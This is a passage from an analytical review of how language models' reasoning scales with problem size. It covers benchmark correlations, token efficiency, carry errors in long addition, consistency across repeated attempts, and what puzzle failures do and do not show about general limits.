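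| Benchmark pair | Correct answers per token | Accuracy | Change in tokens per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.59 | −0.35 |
| CogniLoad and ProofWriter | 0.71 | 0.33 | −0.28 |
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.23 |
| GSM8K and ProofWriter | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

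The median correlation is 0.64 for correct answers per token and 0.34 for accuracy, so token efficiency seems to transfer better. The difference is only suggestive, because with 14 models a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.9, and 0.34 with values from about −0.2 to 0.7. Much of what transfers is probably wordiness, since some models write far more than others whatever the task. The average number of tokens per unit of work has a median correlation of 0.73.

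The last column matters most for scaling because it is the closest of the three to a length exponent. A model's output growth on CogniLoad does not usefully predict its growth on the other three benchmarks. The negative values are small enough to be noise, but how output grows with hardness will probably need to be measured again for a new kind of problem.

Two tests can also rank models similarly without measuring any specific skill in common. *PetriBench* (2026) tests models on Petri nets, a formal notation for systems that change state step by step. Its model ranking agrees closely with the general intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the paper takes this as evidence that it measures broad reasoning ability. But in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' benchmark scores. With a common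 factor this strong, almost any two reasonable tests will rank models similarly. Two tests can even rank models identically while the solve rate falls exponentially on one and slowly on the other as problems get harder.

Model rankings sometimes don't transfer even within arithmetic. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on bare number tasks, such as arithmetic and converting formats, and on GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites grade-school word problems with new numbers. Gemini 3 with minimal thinking led on the bare tasks with 92.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (82.2%) and GPT-5.4 (76.6%). The order reversed on the word problems: GPT-5.4 solved 96.8%, Claude 75.7% and Gemini 26.4%. Gemini's score is suspiciously low, given that the much older Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 95% of the original GSM8K problems, so an answer-format problem may partly explain it. The reversal between GPT-5.4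 and Claude is easier to believe.

### Token count and the quality of reasoning

Researchers can also use puzzles to check whether long chains contain better reasoning. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the puzzles with an average of 12,867 tokens, and Kimi K2 solved 43.8% with 36,343. GPT-5 solved more puzzles and used fewer tokens at every level. Dividing tokens by solve rate gives about 23,700 tokens per correct answer for GPT-5 and 83,000 for Kimi K2.

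To look inside the chains, Berdoz and colleagues turned each one into a graph. The nodes are claims, such as "this cell holds a tent", and arrows lead from each claim to the claims that the model derived from it. They then calculated how a flow that starts at the underived claims and follows the arrows spreads over the graph. Their measure of focus is

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

where V is the number of claims in the graph, C is the smallest number of claims that states the solution, and H is the entropy of the flow, which is higher when the flow is more spread out. If the flow is even over all the claims, η is 0. If it is even over only as many claims as the solution needs, η is 1. With 200 claims and a solution that needs 20, an even flow over 63 claims gives about 0.5.

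On solved puzzles, η was essentially uncorrelated with token count (−0.05), meaning longer chains were neither more nor less focused. Token count rose with the amount of checking relative to solving (correlation 0.53), so the extra tokens mostly went into verification.

The graphs can't explain GPT-5's advantage over Kimi K2, because they come only from open models, whose reasoning chains are visible. The extraction is also noisy. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 extracted inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were entirely correct. Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, but η did rise with the share of correct claims, so η isn't only noise.

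### When a model solves everything

The distilled DeepSeek models fail often enough on lists of up to 500 numbers to give a curve of solve rate against list length. Stronger models may not. In Tomlinson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on majority and triplet matching at the largest sizes.

A perfect score gives very little information about the decay scale. If a model solves all 100 lists of 500 numbers, its true solve rate is probably above 97%. On an exponential curve that starts at 100%, this means only that the decay scale is above about 16,000 numbers. The model might not fail regularly until lists reach that length. At 20 tokens per entry, one solution would then take 320,000 tokens, more than four times the cap in the original experiment, so the result would reflect the cap as much as the model. A better test is probably a task that can require more work without a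 longer input, such as following more pointers through the same list.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) shows why a test needs to include large enough problems. It tested eight models on yes-or-no questions that require increasingly long chains of deduction. Most models declined sharply after a deduction depth of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept pace with GPT-5.5 through depth 12, then declined between 14 and 16, while GPT-5.5 held up until depth 16 and declined at 20 to 22. A test that stopped at depth 12 would have rated the two models about equal.

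Accuracy ceilings can also hide the effect of a change to the experiment. Baherwani and colleagues had models count from 1 to 100 before answering, to see whether meaningless extra tokens would help them calculate silently. GPT-5.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 98.5% to 100%. It had so little room to improve that we can't compare its gain with those of weaker models.

### Adding two long numbers

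In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. The prompt asked for just the answer. Every model became much less accurate on long numbers, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually computed the sum in Python. The models whose accuracy fell included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without code execution, all released in 2025.

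Many of the errors came from carrying. A close carry is a column whose total is 9, where the model may wrongly carry a one, or 10, where it may fail to. About a fifth of the columns in a random problem are like this. Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first mistake. The counts roughly matched a model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with the same probability p, so that

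solve rate = (1 − p)^(number of close carries)

If a model has a 2% chance of an error at each close carry (p = 2%), it gets a 100-digit sum with 20 close carries right 67% of the time. The idea behind an exponential decline has good support because both the solve rates and the positions of the errors are evidence for it.

The other common error was misalignment, or shifting one number sideways before adding, and its rate doesn't rise smoothly with the number of digits. Most of GPT-5's errors were of this kind. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three, so it could do better on a longer number than on a shorter one. Misalignment should matter much less when adding a list of numbers from 0 to 100, so results for long lists and long numbers aren't interchangeable.

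More reasoning effort can undo much of the decline in accuracy. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Gemini 3 with minimal thinking got 63.4% of number tasks right when the numbers were longer than usual. High thinking raised this to 85.0% but used about 21 times as many tokens. On numbers of ordinary length, high thinking lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%. A claim that a model can't do long arithmetic should therefore state the effort setting.

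### One try and every try

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently models answer 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model attempted each question six times. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each averaged only 85.8%.

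GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would get all 16 attempts right on 70% of questions, but it did so on 92.4%. Its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it almost always gets wrong, so four tries instead of one raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, rose from 68.7% to 83.6% with four tries, but would have reached 99% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. A retry formula that treats every question as equally hard is therefore too optimistic for both models.

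Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, and dropped those that too many people missed, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general. The comparison between kinds of question is more useful. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, while the best models were close to perfect on mathematical and algorithmic questions. People showed the opposite pattern and did best on the visual questions.

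More thinking also helped far more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its score for getting all 16 attempts right from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. On the 85 visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 at its highest standard effort setting solved 9, the best result among six models. A relationship between tokens and accuracy measured on lists of numbers is probably weak evidence about how models count objects in a picture.

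### From puzzle failures to a general limit

Several studies, of which *The Illusion of Thinking* is the best known, interpret failures on puzzles as a sign of a deeper limit. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* attributes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to solutions that exceed a model's capacity to track the puzzle's state. Berdoz and colleagues write that the hardest puzzles, which models almost never solved at any token count, suggest fundamental limitations in scaling reasoning.

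The research mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against a general limit on long reasoning. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the outlet Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kelly and colleagues contrast the elementary mistakes that models still make with Alpöge's work and with formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

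Both kinds of result can be true because the conditions differ. In the puzzle experiments, one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, and the model gets no feedback about it. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right about 0.004% of the time. If a checker tests each step and the model redoes the ones that fail, it takes about 1,010 attempts to get all 1,000 steps right. This generously assumes a perfect checker and a fresh 99% chance on each retry, but it shows how a proof checker can replace an exponential decline in solve rate with a small increase in attempts.

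There is some direct, small-scale evidence for this. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) compared ordinary chains of thought with a loop of simple tool calls on arithmetic expressions. At 30 operators, the loop raised the accuracy of three models by 18 to 35 percentage points, so the single-pass setup caused some of the failures on long expressions. On short expressions, the loop sometimes did worse because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

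*LEAD* (2026) offers a way to examine such failures more closely. Its prompts include the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and require the model to write out each move and the resulting position. A program can then distinguish wrong moves from right moves whose resulting positions were recorded incorrectly. Only the wrong moves look like failures to follow the strategy, and tracking positions more accurately could fix the other errors.

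Published mathematical proofs can't be used to calculate a solve rate or a cost per correct answer, because the failed attempts behind them are usually invisible. People also contributed to this work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
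|---|---|---|
| Curves on controlled tasks | How solve rate and length change with size, for one model and setting | Whether the curve holds where the solver must search or choose a method |
| Agreement between rankings | Whether models that do well on one test do well on another | The shape of the curve on either test |
| Repeated runs on simple questions | Whether errors are occasional or fixed to certain questions | How errors grow with instance size |
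| Collapse on a puzzle | That a model fails at this size, with these tools and this cap | A limit on other setups or later models |
| A research result | That a system of models, tools and people can do it at least once | The solve rate, the cost or the effect of model size |

### Questions for any scaling result

- Which axis measures hardness? On tasks that involve search, instance size may explain only part of it.
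- Which model family, and how did its developer train it? A change of base model or a length penalty in training can look like an effect of size.
- Which token cap and effort setting? Gemini 3's accuracy on longer numbers changed by more than 20 points with the thinking level alone.
- Which runs and which problems counted? Averages over correct answers can make weak models look concise. Du and colleagues kept only problems with an average accuracy between 10% and 90%, which leaves out the easiest and the hardest.
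- How many model sizes? Extra runs on the same models don't add points to the slope.
- How far does the claim go beyond the measured range? Across the 95% interval for the addition exponent, the trend puts DeepSeek-R1's decay scale anywhere from about 1,200 to 2,500, and that assumes the power law still holds at that size.
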